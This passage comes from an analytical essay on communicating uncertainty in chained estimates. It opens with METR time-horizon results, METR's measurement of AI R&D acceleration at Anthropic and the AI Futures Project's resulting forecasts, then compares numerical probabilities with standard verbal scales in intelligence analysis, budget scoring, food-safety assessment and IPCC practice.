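According to METR, most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which often shifts the estimate by a factor of two either way. Other choices matter too. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's real results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to fit failures on easy tasks and dropped more steeply. Reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because it did very well on one small group of them.

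METR also has to estimate how long each task takes a person. Its analysis suggests that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. METR thinks correcting for this noise might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the other direction, because METR averages only the successful human attempts. Taking the failed ones into account raises horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in all these variations.

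That result is reassuring because forecasters need the doubling time more than the level, but it covers only errors in the human times. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised yearly growth from about 10x to about 17x with no change in the AI models themselves.

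There is also some doubt about how much progress a doubling of the time horizon represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get more difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A trend line fitted through both stretches treats them as equal progress. In METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report rapid improvement but warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

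### One chain, from a measurement to a date

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they said they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x. They also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration at the time, perhaps 80%.

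The underlying measurements vary a good deal. They come from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), puts growth since October 2025 at 1.9x the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Other analyses of the same scores give 1.1x to 2.9x. The figure falls to 1.4x when models from all developers are included, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier estimate of about 1.7x rose to 1.9x once METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

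Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is the weakest number in the assessment, since METR calls it substantially uncertain and cannot publish its reasons for it.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used these estimates to calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. That matches a doubling of the pace with 80% of the speed-up, on a log scale, credited to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The update concludes that this acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

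In their opening summary, Lifland and colleagues give the range of 1.3x to 3x once, next to METR's 2x estimate. They give no range for the 1.7x that follows or for the five-month lead. Carrying METR's range forward, with AI's share of the acceleration fixed at 80%, gives 1.2x to 2.4x. If that share varies from half to all, the range widens to 1.1x to 3x.

Lifland and colleagues use 1.2x as a possible figure for May 2026, so if the true November figure were at the low end, also 1.2x, AI's contribution would not have grown in six months. That would be consistent with the expectation of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who, according to Mowshowitz, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. It would also shorten the five-month lead over *AI 2027* or turn it into a lag.

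Lifland and colleagues then treat 1.7x as known. Their simulation, the AI Futures Model, projects effective compute from trends in compute, human research labour and automation. They keep only the simulated futures in which AI has sped up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" is February 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. Also requiring the 1.2x for May pushes the median date back.

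In August, even the most aggressive of the group's forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. The surprise is evidence that the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues look for the reasons, but it is also some evidence that METR's figure is too high. An analyst who gave weight to both possibilities would estimate a speed-up below 1.7x and a date somewhat later than February.

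The final forecasts still include some uncertainty. Lifland and colleagues try several simpler methods, which put the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One method gives July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in its parameters. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. But several of the methods rely on data from the same company, including its staff's own reports of how much AI helps them. The methods' errors are therefore likely to be correlated, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

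Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, starts from the same 2x but carries a range through more of the calculation. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Better algorithms are only part of the growth in effective compute, so they must be arriving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimate. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labour, so the researchers' speed-up is the square of that range, 4x to 9x. New ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which leads Cotra to about 10x. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12x.

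Squaring a quantity doubles its error on the log scale, so the starting range matters even more here. Cotra's step from 2x to between 2.5x and 3x is right if better algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of normal growth. Under the same assumption, METR's full range of 1.3x to 3x implies that researchers are working between 2 and 25 times as fast, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find or for AI's share.

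### How the dates moved during 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. Until November it focused mainly on the "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives the median forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, and Eli Lifland.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the move |
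|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods of setting the milestone |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's estimate for Anthropic |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) uses METR's revised set of tasks and adds newly tested models. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that the time horizon doubles every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because of the new models and partly because METR changed its tasks. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Opus 4.6, and now requires an Automated Coder to succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person one year, down from three years. At a doubling time of four months,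 that change alone makes his forecast date about six months earlier.

By August the group had become unhappy with basing its forecasts on time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo assumed that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean 20x uplift. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

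The available uplift estimates give a wide range of dates. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey gave 4x. Starting from 4x moves the date to September 2027, and starting from 1.04x moves it to spring 2030. The method extrapolates the part of the uplift above 1, which is 75 times as large at 4x as at 1.04x.

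All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as some reason for more confidence. But he had chosen the parameters for all of them, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The group also specified that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, whereas its documentation had previously implied that they allowed for deliberate slowdowns.

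Lifland's August forecast ran from June 2027 at the 10th percentile to October 2070 at the 90th. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030. An official given only the two August medians would have seen forecasts just over two years apart, and would not have known that Lifland thought the wait might last more than forty years. Three months later, both forecasters expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

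## The case for numerical probabilities and ranges

People who favour numbers would never report a median without its range. Much of their case comes from intelligence analysis, economics and food safety. The argument that matters most for chained estimates is that an analyst can multiply numbers but not words.

### Assessing uncertainty instead of eliminating it

In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) argue that intelligence analysts should assess uncertainty rather than try to eliminate it. Some questions have no answer yet, such as how China will behave towards the United States in fifteen years. Others have an answer that outsiders cannot reach, such as the state of Iran's nuclear programme. A foreign company's undisclosed training run is like the Iranian case, because the company's engineers know roughly how many FLOP they used. An analyst who learns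 more may discover possibilities that nobody had considered, and Friedman and Zeckhauser see nothing wrong with a range that widens as a result.

They think many standard practices push analysts towards false certainty. One is judging analysts by their "batting average", the share of their predictions that come true. Suppose an analyst in spring 2012 thinks there is a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad will still rule Syria at the end of the year. If she predicts that he will, she can expect 0.6 points. If she instead reports 60% and 40%, and earns whatever probability she gave to the actual outcome, she can expect 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, so she scores better by hiding her doubt.

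The Brier score removes that incentive. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The same analyst can expect a score of 0.24 if she says 60% and 0.40 if she says 100%. David Mandel, a psychologist who studies Canadian intelligence analysis, argues that analysts can score and combine their judgements only if they state them as numbers. Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found that the forecasters had been too cautious.

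Most officials are overconfident when they answer quickly. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners judged how likely various statements were to be true. The statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Ninety-six percent of the officials would have scored better by being less certain throughout. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence. Officials presumably take more care over real assessments than over survey answers.

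The study both supports and complicates the case for numbers. An official's "90%" may be badly wrong and mislead readers who take it at face value. But because the officials gave percentages, their error could be measured and therefore corrected. A random subset of the answers used terms such as "likely" instead and showed the same bias, so vaguer language did not make the officials more cautious. Words can be scored too, but only after someone assigns a number to each term.

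Intelligence reports have rarely stated probabilities as numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates (US intelligence agencies' joint assessments for policymakers) written between 1964 and 1994. Only 16 expressed any probability as a number, even counting phrases such as "close to even". One, a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union, gave numerical probabilities for more than two outcomes.

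They illustrate the problem of leaving out numbers with a 2007 estimate that Iran was "unlikely" to enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. "Unlikely" is consistent with a 10% chance or a 40% chance, and either could be based on solid evidence or on speculation. The word could therefore mean four different things to an official deciding what to do about Iran. An analyst who called the specimen run "unlikely" to exceed 10^26 FLOP would have the same problem. That chance ranged from 13% to 38% depending on the errors and the evidence, and "unlikely" could describe any chance in that range.

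Using words instead of numbers loses the most information for rare events, where "remote" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Friedman and Zeckhauser would also keep a separate rating of analytic confidence, but they object to using it in place of a likelihood, as the 2007 estimate did throughout its main judgements.

### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for reporting a prediction or estimate as if it were known, when the data and assumptions behind it cannot support that. A leading example in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski 2018) is the Congressional Budget Office, which tells Congress what proposed laws would cost. In 2017 the office predicted that a bill to repeal part of President Obama's health law would cut federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It warned that the reactions of states, insurers,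 employers and patients were hard to predict, and said it had aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes, but it gave no range for them.

The economist Alan Auerbach wrote in 1996, about similar predictions for tax changes, that an honest estimator could often report half or twice the published number. That range would put the saving from the 2017 bill between about $170 billion and $670 billion. Manski suggests that the office publish the 10th and 90th percentiles, and keep a single figure within that interval if Congress insists on one.

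Manski has heard several explanations of why analysts leave the range out. The econometrician Jerry Hausman told him in 1988 that clients need a single number and will not accept a bound. A former director of the budget office expected Congress to be highly displeased if the office expressed any uncertainty in its predictions. Manski accepts that these pressures exist but thinks giving in to them does harm, because policymakers who believe a figure is exact see no reason to pay for better evidence. For example, an official who receives the specimen estimate as 5×10^25 FLOP, with no range, has no reason to order the study of electricity use that would narrow the range.

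Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", contradictory figures that are each stated without uncertainty. The 3x and 6x a year for algorithmic efficiency would be an example if two briefings gave them without ranges. Manski recommends reporting what follows from weak assumptions that most people would accept, then showing what stronger assumptions add. The specimen's analyst could give the range for fully correlated errors first and the narrower range for independent errors second. The official can then see that much of the apparent precision comes from the untested assumption that the errors are independent.

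### Passing the error to the next analyst

A chained estimate often passes through several offices. One analyst estimates the compute, another converts it into effective compute, and a third predicts a capability. Suppose the first analyst reports 5×10^25 FLOP ±6.4x, and the second thinks better methods have made that compute six times as effective, give or take a factor of two. If the errors are independent, effective compute is 3×10^26 FLOP ±7.2x, and the third analyst can use that range to predict the capability. If the first analyst had instead reported "about 5×10^25 FLOP, with considerable uncertainty", the second would have had to guess a range or ignore the uncertainty.

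Words like "likely" can also mislead when a conclusion depends on several statements all being true. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses risks in food, defines "likely" as a probability of 66–90%. Suppose an analyst argues that a company bought the chips, had enough power for them, used them for one run, finished it and trained the model from scratch, and calls each step "likely". If the steps are independent, the chance that all five are true is between 13% and 59%. On EFSA's scale that runs from "unlikely" to "about as likely as not", which is lower than a reader would expect after seeing "likely" five times.

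Numbers prevent this only if each range comes with its probability. Epoch AI uses both 80% and 90% ranges, and METR uses 95% ranges. If the specimen's ±6.4x were an 80% range, the 90% range would be ±11x, so the next analyst would understate the uncertainty by reading ±6.4x as a 90% range.

### How risk analysts do it

Risk analysts routinely quantified uncertainty long before anyone needed to estimate AI compute. Granger Morgan and Max Henrion's *Uncertainty* (1990), a standard textbook, advises policy analysts to be explicit about what they do not know and to test how much each uncertain input affects the result. It measures the benefit of this work by the "expected value of including uncertainty", which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the decision-maker takes the uncertainty into account.

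Suppose an inquiry into the specimen run would cost $10 million and would prevent the entire $100 million cost of missing a run above 10^26 FLOP. An official who has only the central figure, which is below the threshold, does nothing, at an expected cost of $27 million. An official who also knows there is a 27% chance that the run exceeded the threshold orders the inquiry, so including the uncertainty saves an expected $17 million. If the inquiry cost $40 million, neither official would order it, and the percentage would be worth nothing for that decision.

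EFSA requires this approach in its own scientific assessments. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) tell assessors in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* to define the quantity so that a true value exists at least in principle, list everything that makes it uncertain, and express the combined effect of as many of those uncertainties as possible as a probability. Under the guidance, assessors should use data where possible but may rely on expert judgement if they have at least some relevant evidence.

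Assessors must list separately whatever they cannot quantify. For each item, they must explain which part of the assessment it affects, why they could not quantify it, and what they assumed about it. They may not call an item "minor" or "large". Assessors who know enough to use such a word know enough to make a rough numerical judgement, and must include that judgement in the probability. Leaving an item out is worse, since readers will usually assume that it has no effect.

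The guidance also has a method for assessors who do not know whether their errors are related. Suppose there is less than a 10% chance that a food contains more than 10 mg of a substance per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that people eat more than 0.2 kg of it a day. However the errors are related, the chance that people take in more than 2 mg a day is then below 15%, because they could only do so if the concentration were above 10 mg per kilogram or they ate more than 0.2 kg.

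Each of the five links in the specimen estimate has a 5% chance of lying above the top of its range, so the method shows that the chance of a run above 2.3×10^27 FLOP is below 25%. If the links were independent, the chance would be about one in 3,000. The method's limit is therefore safe but often loose, and for the 10^26 threshold the method gives no useful limit.

When the law requires a yes or no, Benford and colleagues want assessors and decision-makers to agree on a level of "practical certainty", a probability close enough to 0% or 100% to count as an answer. If they chose 5% and 95% for whether a run passed 10^26 FLOP, assessors would have to report the example estimate of 27% as inconclusive.

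EFSA has been introducing this guidance gradually since 2018. According to EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*, risk managers from the European Commission and member states stressed at a 2021 workshop on the guidance that accessible information about uncertainty was useful. This is encouraging, but officials who attend a two-day workshop on uncertainty are probably more interested in the subject than most.

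### The Defense Intelligence Agency's trial

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried giving its readers percentages half a century ago. In the early 1970s, officials in the White House and the Pentagon complained that intelligence reports hid uncertainty behind vague language. The most persistent were Robert Ellsworth, who became deputy secretary of defense, and Anthony Cordesman, who worked for him. Generals at the DIA were frustrated too. One of them, Samuel Wilson, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, so could intelligence analysts (Marchio, 2014, *If the Weatherman Can*).

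The trial began in January 1976. In selected reports, analysts gave a percentage for how likely a judgement was to be right and a letter from A to C for how much confidence they had in their sources. The agency then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, which they felt gave them more confidence in the agency's judgements and made briefings that drew on them more credible. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. They found numbers most useful in reports on current events and somewhat less useful in estimates, which would include a compute estimate. In July the agency dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all major judgements in its Defense Intelligence Notices, one of its main series of reports.

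Several of the analysts warned that a percentage could suggest more precision than the data or an analyst's hunch justified. Don Mathis, who wrote such reports at the time, later said that the numbers did not always work well, partly because some analysts had too little training and because the agency did not consistently track whether their judgements came true.

The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably continued in some form for two more years. Marchio found no definitive explanation for its end, but the departure of its supporters seems to have mattered most. Ellsworth left in January 1977, and Wilson, by then the agency's director, retired that summer. The next director, Eugene Tighe, had doubted in 1975 that quantifying uncertainty was feasible or useful. Demand outside the Pentagon was weak. In April 1977, a CIA study interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence,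 and none mentioned the experiments with numbers as an example to follow. A year later, one Pentagon office singled out DIA's percentages for praise.

The trial showed that analysts could produce percentages routinely and that some readers wanted them. It was a much weaker test of whether numbers improve decisions. Only 17% of the readers replied, and they may have been the most enthusiastic. Their greater confidence in the agency was justified only if the percentages were accurate. The agency lacked the consistent records needed to check this, so it did not get the main benefit that Mandel claims for numbers.

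### Do numbers feign knowledge?

The most common objection to this view is still the DIA analysts' worry that a percentage looks like a measurement. A figure like "27%" looks careful even if it comes from five guesses multiplied together. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes experts who avoid stating their uncertainty explicitly for this reason.

Those who favour numbers reply that analysts can choose how precise to be. Benford and colleagues advise assessors to adjust a judgement they find too precise, such as by giving a range of probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest rounding most probabilities to the nearest five percentage points. A wide range shows the reader how little the analyst knows. The specimen's fully correlated range, for example, shows an official that the run may have been far below every legal threshold or far above them all. Vague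 wording can also make analysts seem more certain than they are. Climate scientists have found that readers took imprecise forecasts as more confident than the forecasters intended.

This reply to the charge of false precision works only if analysts make their ranges wide enough, and the survey of officials suggests that untrained people do not. It is also unclear how readers will interpret the numbers. Hart, Maxim and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which accompanies EFSA's rules for assessors, that researchers still know little about how to convey uncertainty so that non-scientists can make informed decisions.

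An analyst who followed this approach, with the probabilities rounded to five points, would brief the specimen estimate like this:

> The company's training run used an estimated 5×10^25 FLOP, with a 90% range of 8×10^24 to 3×10^26 and a 25% chance that it exceeded 10^26. If the errors in the inputs all share one cause, the range is 1×10^24 to 2×10^27 and the chance of exceeding 10^26 is 40%. Both sets of figures assume the company used only its own chips, because there is no evidence of how much computing power it rented.

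## The case for standard wording with a separate confidence rating

The Defense Intelligence Agency used percentages for a few years at most. American intelligence agencies have since settled on a short list of terms, each with an official range of probabilities, and they rate the evidence behind each judgement separately. Supporters of this approach want readers to know roughly how likely something is without mistaking an analyst's opinion for a measurement.

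### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In early 1951, American intelligence agencies were trying to judge whether the Soviet Union's eastern European allies would invade Yugoslavia, whose leader, Tito, had broken with Moscow. The CIA's February draft of *NIE-29* (1951) concluded that the allies were capable of attacking and that the possibility "cannot be overlooked", but that recent signs neither proved nor disproved that they intended to. The version issued in March called an attack that year "a serious possibility".

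Sherman Kent sat on the board that oversaw the drafting. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964), he recalls that the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had all agreed to the phrase, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

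Kent and a colleague, Maxwell Foster, drew up a chart to stop this happening again. Their first version matched 11 phrases with odds, but those distinctions were finer than the evidence could support or readers would notice. The final chart had five steps: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They reserved "possible" for things that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, and allowed no adjective in front of it. By that rule, the February draft had the better wording. It reported that an attack could happen and that the signs did not show whether it would, and adding "serious" made this sound like an estimate of the odds.

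Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", accused him of giving language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers are poets too, and would miss an exact meaning however carefully he wrote. Kent admitted this and gave up on printing the chart in every estimate. Other offices also used scales that conflicted with his. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for his "almost certain". A survey published alongside the essay, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

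### The American rule today

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to use one of two sets of terms when they express a likelihood.

| Likelihood | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
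| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts must also explain why they are uncertain, for example because information is missing or old, and how much a judgement depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name indicators, which are developments that would make them more or less sure. For the specimen estimate, an analyst would have to say that nobody has counted the company's chips and that the 27% chance of a run above 10^26 FLOP depends on assuming that the errors are independent. The obvious indicator would be the data centre's electricity use.

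Under the directive, an analyst's confidence in a judgment may rest on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. An analyst who gives a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood, because the combination is hard to read. "We have low confidence that the run is unlikely to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP" could mean that the evidence is poor or that the run probably did exceed that amount. According to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI (2024) released, the rule came from complaints by senior readers. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, responded in 2013 with guidance that separated the two.

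The 2015 directive replaced one from 2007 and made Cardillo's guidance a rule for every agency. According to the US Intelligence Community, the director reapproved the standards in June 2023. Technical amendments since 2015 have left the seven bands unchanged, but have added annual training and given more independence to the official who hears analysts' complaints. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists the rule, but it may change because a notice there says all such policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

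### Britain and the climate panel

British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives its bands as "remote chance" (up to about 5%), "highly unlikely" (10–20%), "unlikely" (25–35%), "realistic possibility" (40–50%), "likely" (55–75%), "highly likely" (80–90%) and "almost certain" (95% and above). The edges are approximate, with gaps of about five points between most bands, and an analyst whose probability falls in a gap has to round it. The gaps keep neighbouring terms apart, whereas on the American scale "unlikely" and "roughly even chance" meet at 45%. "Realistic possibility" breaks Kent's rule about adjectives, but the scale does give it a numerical range.

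British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, using a standard tool that covers the information they have, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Volatility matters for AI compute because a good count of a company's chips in January may be useless by the autumn. The analysts then explain in writing where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also asks them to identify new intelligence collection that would change their uncertainty.

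The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, also separates likelihood from confidence. Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), report authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and its agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". The likelihood terms overlap, since "likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%.

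IPCC authors are supposed to state how likely an event is only when their confidence is high or very high. If they know a quantity only to within an order of magnitude, they give a confidence level but no likelihood, and they separately rate any assumption that strongly affects the result. This rule would apply to many compute estimates. When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a probability range or a full distribution to any of the standard terms. The IPCC therefore uses words partly as a fallback when the evidence cannot support numbers.

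The same term can mean different things in these schemes. "Likely" starts at 55% on the American and British scales and at 66% for the IPCC and EFSA. NATO starts it at 60%, according to a comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. A 57% chance that a company has passed a threshold would be "likely" in an American report but not in a NATO one.

### What standard terms do well

An official who receives reports from many offices can compare them only if the offices use the same words to mean the same things. Fixed terms also make changes in judgement visible. American analysts must explain how a major judgement differs from the one they last published, and a move from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance" clearly needs explaining. A percentage can change whenever someone reruns a simulation, so a reader who sees 27% become 29% may look for a reason that does not exist. Managers can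 also check how analysts use fixed terms. ODNI evaluates hundreds of reports from all the agencies, surveys thousands of analysts and managers each year, and reports the results to Congress.

The separate rating is most useful when readers cannot inspect the evidence. Epoch AI can publish its whole calculation, so anyone who doubts its assumed utilisation can substitute another figure. An intelligence officer whose chip count comes from an informant at a reseller cannot publish the evidence, but can report that the count has a single, possibly biased source. The American directive requires analysts to describe such weaknesses, including the chance that someone is deceiving them.

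Even people who want numbers see the need for a separate confidence rating. In 2011 President Obama's advisers gave him widely differing probabilities that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, and he concluded that the odds were 50–50. Jeffrey Friedman told WUSF (2014) that this gave the most weight to the lowest and least credible estimates. He thought the advisers should have given the president a single weighted average of their estimates and clearly stated how confident they were.

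Official British guidance uses words because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and readers may take a figure such as 55% as more precise than it is. The same concern applies to the specimen estimate, even though it comes from a calculation. The chance that the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP ranges from 27% to 38%, depending on how closely the errors are correlated. Analysts who assume different correlations will disagree about the percentage, but they will all write "unlikely" on the American scale.

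That agreement is a drawback when the decision depends on the difference. If the inquiry that could prevent a $100 million loss cost $30 million, it would be worth ordering at 38% but not at 27%, and an official told only "unlikely" would have to guess. Kent thought a 30% chance of something important was highly significant, and that calling it "improbable" would sound more dismissive than the analyst intended. He advised using a few more words in such cases. For the specimen, these could be "unlikely, but with about a one-in-four chance", though that brings back the number.

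### What "confidence" measures

The National Intelligence University paper is the most detailed criticism of confidence ratings from inside the American agencies. After the failure of the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, Congress required analysts to express their uncertainty or confidence properly. The 2007 directive required them to state a level of confidence without defining it. Most agencies used the same three levels, high, moderate and low, but did not agree on the criteria for them. All gave the most weight to the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

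*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces ODNI's explanation that high confidence generally means good information from several sources, and low confidence fragmentary, poorly corroborated or questionable information. But analysts appeared to choose "moderate" for most reports, which gives readers very little information. The paper found that the 2015 revision had not ended the confusion, and sought colleagues' views on whether to improve the guidance, rebuild the ratings, replace them or do nothing.

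One problem is that the same evidence affects both likelihood and confidence. In the paper's example of two invented countries, an analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia and that confidence in this is moderate, but not that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and that confidence is low, because poor evidence can't justify near-certainty.

The overlap between likelihood and confidence is worse in a calculated estimate. Poor information about the example company's chips has already widened the band, which has moved the likelihood towards 50%. If the analyst then adds "low confidence", an official may discount the judgement a second time for the same weakness.

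*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that a confidence rating is most useful when it shows how far a probability might shift in response to new information. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) divides confidence into three parts: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. In one experiment, each part had a distinct effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In another, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty could consistently tell the three parts apart.

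The specimen estimate illustrates responsiveness. Its 90% range for the number of chips in the run is about 3,000 to 68,000, so learning the true number could move the chance of a run above 10^26 FLOP to anywhere from almost zero to about 92%. An official who knew this would understand what "low confidence" meant and why a better count was worth paying for.

### Whether analysts follow the rules

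In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst complains that only "a tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the American framework. The analyst blames its seven bands, which they say force overly fine distinctions, and proposes four. This is one person's recollection, and the essay adds that analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely", which are both on the official scale. It is unclear whether analysts have the official percentages in mind when they use these words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that readers often ignore such guidelines, so readers may not have the percentages in mind either.

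Older reports give more reason for doubt. In *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, Kesselman (2008) counted words in the main judgements of American intelligence estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", which was used more than 700 times and does not appear on any scale of uncertainty.

The IPCC has had similar difficulties with a much smaller group of authors. *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) notes that the panel had not updated its 2010 guidance despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a process that others could repeat.

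Defenders of the standards answer that they should be used better and more widely. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* accepts that they can become a bureaucratic performance, but warns that officials now get much of their information from commercial services, dashboards and AI tools that follow no shared standard. Polished graphics, such as a smooth line showing the growth of Chinese compute, can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. The essay argues that such displays should state uncertainty and confidence, as written reports do.

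### Combining ratings along a chain

The American, British and IPCC schemes have no rule for combining the ratings of successive links. Kent faced this problem with the phrase "we believe it likely." If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, the phrase should mean 56%. He thought this ridiculous, because writers who add "we believe" are only being modest, and he ruled that only "likely" should count. That works for a redundant phrase, but the links of a chained estimate are separate claims whose errors combine.

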